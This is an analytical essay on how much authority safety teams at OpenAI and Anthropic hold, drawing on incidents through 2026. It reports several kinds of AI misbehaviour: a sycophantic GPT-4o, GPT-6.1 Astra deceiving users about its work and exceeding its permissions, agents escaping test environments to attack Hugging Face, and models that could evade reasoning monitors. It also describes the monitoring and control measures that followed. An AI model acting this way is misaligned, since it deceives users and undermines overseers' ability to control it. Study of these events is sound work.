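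The promise was ambiguous, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the team might have been due 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise before the summer of 2026, more than two years after it disbanded the team. The 20 per cent also applied only to the compute OpenAI owned on the day of the announcement. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 units would have been only 2.5 per cent of the total after three years.

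Kahn's sources give stronger evidence that the team was short of chips than that the company broke its pledge. The public pledge, which had no schedule, gave the team something to appeal to but no right to decide how the company used its computers.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling for compute. Five of Kahn's sources supported this and said the shortage had grown worse after the crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its budget. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the shortage cannot have begun as punishment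 for Sutskever's vote.

Leike's complaint went beyond compute. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarised him as saying that the company had given the team too few resources and too little say over its work, although the team was supposed to act as a check on the researchers building the models. A team that cannot run experiments will find fewer problems, which makes it easier to close.

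OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work must keep pace with each new model. They wanted more of that work to be rigorous testing of models under development, and less of it to be theoretical work on future ones. This is a serious argument, and an executive who believed it could have refused the team's requests in good faith, but it does not explain why the company had promised the 20 per cent ten months earlier.

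OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research operation (Goldman, 2024). The company presented this as bringing them out of isolation. This has some merit, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may hear about a fault months earlier. But she then reports to a manager who wants the model finished. Holmes, writing in The Information, thought critics had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI likewise moved the Preparedness team's work into other groups when it dissolved that team in August 2026.

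### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The clearest case of a company overruling expert doubts because of other evidence is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

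According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced designers who test each model by talking to it before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update on the basis of these impressions alone, but decided to launch it, which it later called "the wrong call".

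The testers had no veto and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, made no formal objection, so this was an override only in a loose sense. They worked on the model's behaviour in general and were not a safety team. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. It measured problems such as deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress.

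Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a premature release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, was more sympathetic. Its writer pointed out that odd models are common during development and that people who spend long enough with one begin to doubt their own judgement. Against those doubts, OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements that looked fine.

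Those several measurements were not fully independent. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in it. The testers' assessments were among the few checks without this flaw.

A vague doubt can also be worth acting on when waiting does little harm. Suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 6 in 10 of the faulty updates and 2 in 10 of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 1 in 4 chance of a serious fault. If another week of testing would find the fault, the delay is worthwhile as long as it does less than a quarter of the harm a bad launch would. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about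 a year, so delaying a sixth would probably have done it little harm.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. The embarrassment seems to have given later testers more authority. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a doubt was serious enough, or whether a tester could appeal. A product manager can still cite good metrics to dismiss a tester's concern that a model feels slightly off. The promise would be more credible if OpenAI published an example of an update it had held back because of a tester's concerns.

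### Three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the incident. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. He said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

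Korbak believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, one of the main ways to catch them misbehaving. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability, said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking secrets and denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

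OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement in full.

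The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a rule and also be unwelcome for other reasons. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rule. Suppose 30 employees had shared similar material with outsiders, 6 of them were known critics, and the company fired 3 of the 30. If criticism played no part in the choice, all 3 would be critics only about 1 time in 200. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the three signatories addressed their letter, is well placed to ask for the real figures.

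None of the three seems to have held a veto, so OpenAI did not remove a decision right when it fired them. But their work gave others information, and losing such people can weaken a right that still exists on paper, because a committee that can halt a release needs someone to tell it that a model has become harder to monitor. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not do so in the way he expected. It signed a new agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed.

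Shortly before the firings, Toner said in a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, that outside auditors whom a company admits voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She suggested giving the auditors legal protection. Employees who answer the auditors' questions would need it at least as much, because a company can dismiss those employees without cancelling the audit.

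## AI company decisions that safety findings delayed, limited or stopped

Safety findings held up several models and training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Safety teams may deserve only part of the credit, because a finding can stop a model even if the team that reported it has no decision rights. If a chief executive cancels a launch while reporters are still asking about last month's accident, press attention may have mattered more than the test result. Each hold could reflect the safety team's authority, the leaders' own judgement or outside pressure, and often a mixture of these.

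### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model wrote better than its predecessor and needed less human help with long tasks, but it deceived users more often about what it had and had not done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian report that relays The Wall Street Journal. It also sometimes started work without asking permission or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

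The model therefore missed two standards, one for staying within what the user had authorised and one for reporting honestly on its work. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between the first standard and "avoiding laziness", on which the model had improved. Training that rewards persistence can teach a model to try to get around missing permissions. For example, if a user asks a model to tidy a shared folder and one file is locked, a lazy model gives up, while a persistent one may look for the password.

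The five questions can be only partly answered for this case. According to Beaumont in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, so safety staff probably objected before the decision. OpenAI has not said who decided, but its framework gave the final decision to Altman or his delegate. The safety staff had real authority if whoever decided wanted to launch and gave way to them. But he may have read the same two evaluations, agreed with the staff, and used his own authority.

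The company might also have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. Users dislike a model that misreports its own work, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have done the same. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

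If outside pressure contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back the model, it more likely came from the run of incidents that summer and autumn than from President Trump. Days before the news, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone onto government websites without authorisation. If it had then released a model that had exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's own tests, the next incident would have been very hard to explain. The news did come a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, but the Journal broke the story and may have chosen the day. Trump had also dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so he is unlikely to have pressed OpenAI to hold back a model.

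After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI said that behaviour problems could block a launch. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a public example of the company keeping that promise. This was an easier case than GPT-4o, though, because safety staff had two poor evaluation results to point to, while the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was off.

OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model. InfoCity reports that the company planned to train it further with reinforcement learning, use it to build later GPT-6 models, and study what had caused the faults. A cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, went on sale. The hold therefore applied to one product, and the safety findings were to inform work on the next one.

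Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on the company's word alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that outsiders needed a way to find out how such decisions were made, and that the decisions should not depend on a voluntary process alone. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not fix the fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". Baronchelli pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

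### The pause in August

OpenAI had already held back some training that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never intended to release drove the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let individual projects resume as it checked them.

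Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold then.

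A written rule probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down in the Astra case. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold, and committed itself to safeguards during development, well before anyone knew which model would reach it. Setting such thresholds is a form of planning authority, which the Safety Advisory Group shares. But the rule still left OpenAI a choice. It could have continued on the grounds that nobody had yet shown that Astra was over the threshold. Instead, it treated its uncertainty as a reason to slow down, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

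The rule is a weaker explanation for the wider pause, because the pause covered models that had neither attacked Hugging Face nor reached a Critical threshold. Altman told Axios that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This suggests that the pause came from the leaders' judgement, although a chief executive would probably describe the decision as his own even if others had pressed for it.

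Pressure from rivals explains little of OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work in August. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic, its closest competitor, had said that Anthropic's most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Such pressure is a more plausible explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because by the end of September Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had endorsed the idea.

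There is also little evidence of government pressure in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI may have done so because it expected someone to demand the information, but nobody seems to have ordered the delay.

OpenAI's staff may have pressured the company without having any decision right. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of the company's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems before Jain. If Freedman is right, the safety staff influenced the decision through the threat of leaving, much as the rest of OpenAI's staff had influenced the board in 2023.

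The pause led to better monitoring, at least by OpenAI's own test. The company replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards running. The safeguards alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The 30-hour margin is wide, but the replay probably overstates how well the safeguards would catch a new attack, because engineers had already studied this one.

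### The pause in September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get out of its offline environment and sent queries to a public chatbot. The new monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

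OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false or else pause the activity. This alert was real, and staff took about five times as long to stop the run. The teams may have blocked the model's internet access sooner and left the run going, or the alert may not have had the highest priority. Either would reasonably explain the delay, but if neither is true, staff had permission to stop the run and hesitated to use it.

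OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, teams of the company's own AI agents then tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown flaws, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut the training systems off from the internet. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

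The safety finding clearly affected what happened, since the pause began with a breach and ended after repairs. It is much less clear who controlled the restart. OpenAI set the condition for restarting, judged when it had met that condition, and told the public three weeks later. The condition was confidence, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result such as ten days of attacks without an escape.

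OpenAI has since made stopping a task depend less on a person's willingness to intervene. Under the Control Room system, every research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and the monitor can itself stop a task. If the system breaks down, all requests to the models stop until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The important decision rights now belong to whoever approves the safety justifications and whoever may restart a task after the monitor has stopped it.

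### Releases with limits

On 3 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the phased release was meant to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their own systems first, and compares it to Anthropic's earlier restricted release of Claude Mythos, whose abilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny.

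OpenAI meant another limit to last longer. It built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks and kept its strongest functions for a small group of trusted testers. The withheld ability was valuable, because Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra solved 88 per cent of the tasks in one reverse-engineering test at the first attempt, compared with 55.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

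A safety team is more likely to win limits on a release than a cancellation, because limits cost the company less. OpenAI could still sell Astra for office work, programming and research. But leaders who worried about lawsuits could have chosen the same limits without any safety team, and regulators' interest in Mythos gave them a reason to. The limits on both models therefore appear to result from a safety finding, but they are weak evidence of who had the authority to impose them.

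Another finding about Astra did not delay its release. OpenAI's tests showed that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model, arguing that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. On the day of the launch, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that outside experts were also alarmed by a design choice that made Astra more efficient. They feared it might bring forward the day when people can no longer follow what AI agents are thinking. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, said he had repeatedly warned about the same danger.

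OpenAI had set a threshold for hacking ability in advance, and under that threshold it slowed and restricted Astra. Astra's ability to evade monitors led to a published warning and more research. This difference suggests that a safety finding has more effect when a threshold has been agreed beforehand, though OpenAI may also have considered the hacking more dangerous. Such a threshold is not always necessary, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for problems with honesty and obedience, which are not among the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks.

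### Anthropic's delays

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. This changed the conditions of the release but did not stop it. In the summer of 2026, the company paused some of its evaluations and training environments, although it maintained that its most capable models did not require a general pause.

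Anthropic's largest announced delay was to its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, according to the extract in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

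This case is stronger evidence than the others that leaders acted on their own judgement. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, and it seems to have delayed even though its written rules didn't require it to. Amodei also denied that any incident, or any credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

Other pressures may also have contributed to the delay. Amodei announced it in an essay that called for more regulation and an industry slowdown, and a company can more easily ask others to slow down after doing so itself. Anthropic could also afford to wait. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Amodei's phrase "we recently decided" could describe a decision that he made alone or one that safety staff had demanded for months. Knowing what Anthropic's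 Responsible Scaling Officer advised, and when, would help clarify how the decision was made.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. That may matter more than the six-week delay, because those researchers can keep finding faults after the delay ends.

### What the holds cost

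Most of the holds were short, and training or a new release soon followed.

| What the company held back | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in August | GPT-6 Astra went on release on 3 September |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under stricter security |
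| OpenAI: training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra went on release on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic planned to start in January |

Customers probably waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model because OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on which day in October it would have come out. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost 20 per cent less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra, but was more dangerous in one respect by OpenAI's own ratings. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened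 its filters in response. A more capable model can still be safer to use if it stays within its permissions, so the best evidence that the hold improved the product would be GPT-6.2's results in the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 did badly.

OpenAI lost ground in the meantime. After GPT-6 Astra's release, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some programming tests. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, above Carbon's 60 but below Fable's 65, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Releasing GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI ahead for a few weeks. Investors were not deterred, since OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched GPT-6.2, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping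 Prior Release* (2026).

The continuing safeguards may use more of a company's resources than the pauses. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Because monitoring adds a 20 per cent overhead, a team whose models were all monitored would get about a sixth less done on the same computers for as long as the monitoring lasted, while a two-week pause takes less than 4 per cent of a year. Safety staff choosing between a pause and a permanent monitoring requirement might do better to ask for monitoring, even though it would attract less attention.

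### Records that would separate the explanations

A press statement that a model failed its safety tests is about equally likely whether the launch was stopped by the safety team's authority, by outside pressure, or by leaders who would have stopped it anyway, so it does little to show which explanation is right. A company could provide stronger evidence, such as a record showing that the chief executive had planned to launch until the safety team recommended against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a record would turn up in 6 of 10 cases in which the team's authority made the difference, 3 of 10 in which outside pressure did, and 1 of 10 in which the leaders would have stopped anyway. An observer who first gave each explanation equal weight should, after seeing the record, raise the probability that the team's authority explains the hold from 33 to 60 per cent.

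The most useful documents on GPT-6.1 Astra would be the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the last launch plan before it, both dated. It would also help to know whether "the bar" the model missed was a number and, if so, when someone wrote it down. If staff set that number before the tests, they had something close to planning authority. The decision was more likely the executives' own if they chose the number after seeing the results.

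Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with older models could test whether outside pressure influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and has said that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations. If it also did worse than Sol, OpenAI may have applied its existing standard. If it did better than Sol, OpenAI's standard must have risen between July and September, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Embarrassment could explain that change, but so could what OpenAI learned from the attack, or a belief that a more capable model needs a stricter limit.

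The safety team's influence would be easiest to see if OpenAI withheld a profitable model when no incident was in the news, its rivals were speeding up and the chief executive had argued for launch. Outside pressure and the leaders' own judgement could then explain very little of the decision. None of the 2026 holds met those conditions.

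## What safety staff say, and whether they fall silent

Outsiders can often see that a company held back a model, but only insiders know who argued for that decision and who gave way. Some insiders have spoken publicly, and their statements can be used to test the absorption view. If taking part in a company's decisions quietens critics, senior safety staff should be among the quietest.

### Three choices in September 2026

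The researcher Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he did not call it fake. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to make companies "skip steps in the oversight process" (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). His resignation therefore reflects a forecast about Anthropic and is weak evidence that its executives had overruled anyone.

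Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, stayed and publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about systems that improve their own successors, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*.

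Paul Christiano, by contrast, returned to OpenAI, where he had worked from 2017 to 2021. In September he joined the board of its nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

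All three thought the danger was serious, so their jobs explain their different choices better than their views of the risk do. Coxon's work made models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost someone who had been helping it go faster. If Hubinger left, it would lose someone whose job is to find out what could go wrong. Christiano gained a share in a veto. Coxon allowed for this difference when he spoke about colleagues who stay to work on safety. "Maybe it's a mistake to just leave," he said in NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026).

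Christiano's statement is also a useful dated record of what he thought at the start. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and warned that these were subjective estimates. A steady 4 per cent a year would come to about 11.5 per cent over three years, so his figures imply that he expected the risk to rise to roughly 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. If he gives much lower figures in 2027 and can point to better safeguards, the committee may have achieved something, but if he can't point to anything new, co-optation becomes a more plausible explanation for the lower figures. He could also go on saying that OpenAI is not on track while the committee stops nothing, which would leave him in much the same position as George Ball, the official doubter on Vietnam.

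### General warnings and particular objections

Like Hubinger, Samuel Marks spoke while still employed. He leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and said that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He stressed that he was speaking for himself, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*. These statements are strong evidence against the idea that working at an AI company silences people altogether.

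But these warnings are general, and neither man named a model that he thought Anthropic should have withheld. A company's confidentiality rules can allow an employee to say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but stop her from saying that her team opposed last week's launch and the chief executive overruled it. That statement would disclose an internal decision and probably break her contract. It would also be much more informative about whether decision rights work.

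In an earlier post, *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger asked the public what Anthropic should do differently. He said that finding the company's mistakes was a core responsibility of his team, Alignment Stress-Testing. He promised to read every answer but said he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private. One reader praised the team's work but doubted that it would challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. The reader thought Anthropic acted as though its models were quite unlikely to be scheming against it, and that strong evidence to the contrary might substantially change its approach. The team may have been looking for such evidence all along without outsiders knowing.

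Staff may also soften what they say without being ordered to. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers word their statements carefully to sound reasonable in the press and voice their fears in private. He named nobody, so the claim is hard to check. In a milder example, Carlsmith (2025) disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had shown the essay, which discusses safety-minded people at AI companies, to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He also wrote that he spoke only for himself. This may have been a courtesy that changed nothing, but a writer who knows that his future employer will read his draft has a reason to write it carefully.

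### Shares, secrets and dismissals

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI as well. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

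Vesting mainly affects when people speak. Suppose a researcher decides in September that her company is behaving recklessly, and shares worth $2 million vest in November. She can wait eight weeks, keep the money and then resign. Outsiders hear the warning late, perhaps after the launch she was worried about. If the company grants her new shares every year, there is always another date to wait for. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids former staff to criticise the company, goes further if it puts their shares at stake, because then no date ever comes after which they can speak freely.

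Hubinger and Marks spoke out even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that some reports put as high as $2 trillion. According to Fortune, sceptics see warnings of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. That might explain an estimate of 10 per cent, but it is a poor explanation for telling investors that the company has no plan for the problem.

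Dismissal is a more direct threat than lost shares. After OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026, they wrote that communications about their firing had chilled a culture of open disagreement, the Associated Press reported. In a post that The Indian Express reprinted, Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

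OpenAI said that it had debates about safety every day, often "spirited and highly critical", and that it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The firings could frighten remaining staff even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Without the details, they know that someone broke the rules but not exactly what the rules forbid. A cautious employee who talks to METR as part of her job will then say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three by publishing examples of what staff may tell an outside assessor.

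Silence can also spread well beyond the people who are most afraid. Suppose five researchers share the same worry. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on. If the first speaks, all five do. If the company dismisses her beforehand, the other four stay silent, though they are just as worried. The number of people who speak is therefore a poor guide to how many share their worry. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks something like the first outcome happened after Coxon resigned, and calls it a preference cascade.

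### The man who drafted the rules

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, in the same week that the firings became public, is directly relevant to the earlier example of a critic who is given the plan to write. Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Much of OpenAI's safety work was his own, so he had more to lose than most by attacking it. He still wrote, in the essay that thezvi quotes, that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

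Robinson's case counts against the strongest version of the absorption view, that writing the plan stops the writer from ever dissenting. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the work delays dissent. He spoke out after the twelfth launch, and outsiders can't tell what he thought at the fourth. He says the need was new because the systems had become far more dangerous within six months. He also criticized OpenAI's culture more than specific rules. People who have drafted rules may be slow to blame them, but Robinson was also in a good position to know whether anyone took the rules seriously.

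Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. So at least some employees were still arguing in public about OpenAI's methods, though neither of these two disclosed an internal decision.

### The letter that employers endorsed

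In July 2026, leading figures at several AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to do so alone. The signatories included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Insider.gr's Greek news report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

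Amodei's name was missing from the letter at first. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that he may have waited to avoid pressuring his employees, or that the organisers may have kept him out of it until they published. Altman's name was missing too, but OpenAI's company account reposted the letter with what looked like an official endorsement. The blog post speculates that OpenAI was trying to please both its safety-minded staff and the Trump administration.

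The employers' support makes the letter weaker evidence of dissent, because an employee who signs beneath the chief executive's name risks very little. Those who signed before Amodei's name appeared risked more, unless they already knew he approved.

The request was also easy for a company to endorse. The letter described an option that society might need, so a company could support it and still start a new training run. If the signatories had asked Anthropic to cancel its next training run, signing would have committed Amodei to something expensive. In August, about a month after he signed, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no general pause.

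Still, the endorsement may help staff later, because an employee who asks for a delay can now quote her chief executive, who would find it awkward to call her an extremist. The letter may also have recorded views that staff had already privately persuaded their leaders to adopt. The dates of internal drafts and conversations would help to show whether staff persuaded the leaders or the leaders approved a letter that required little of them.

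### Working inside

The best argument for working inside an AI company is that the company will build the next model whether or not a particular safety researcher takes part. If she leaves, she loses access to the model and the chance to argue for a delay, and someone less careful may get her job. Coxon told NPR that many of his colleagues think the race is inevitable and stay to make it safer. On this argument, an insider's influence is worth having even if she loses most disputes.

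Her influence may also reach other companies. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical essay, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

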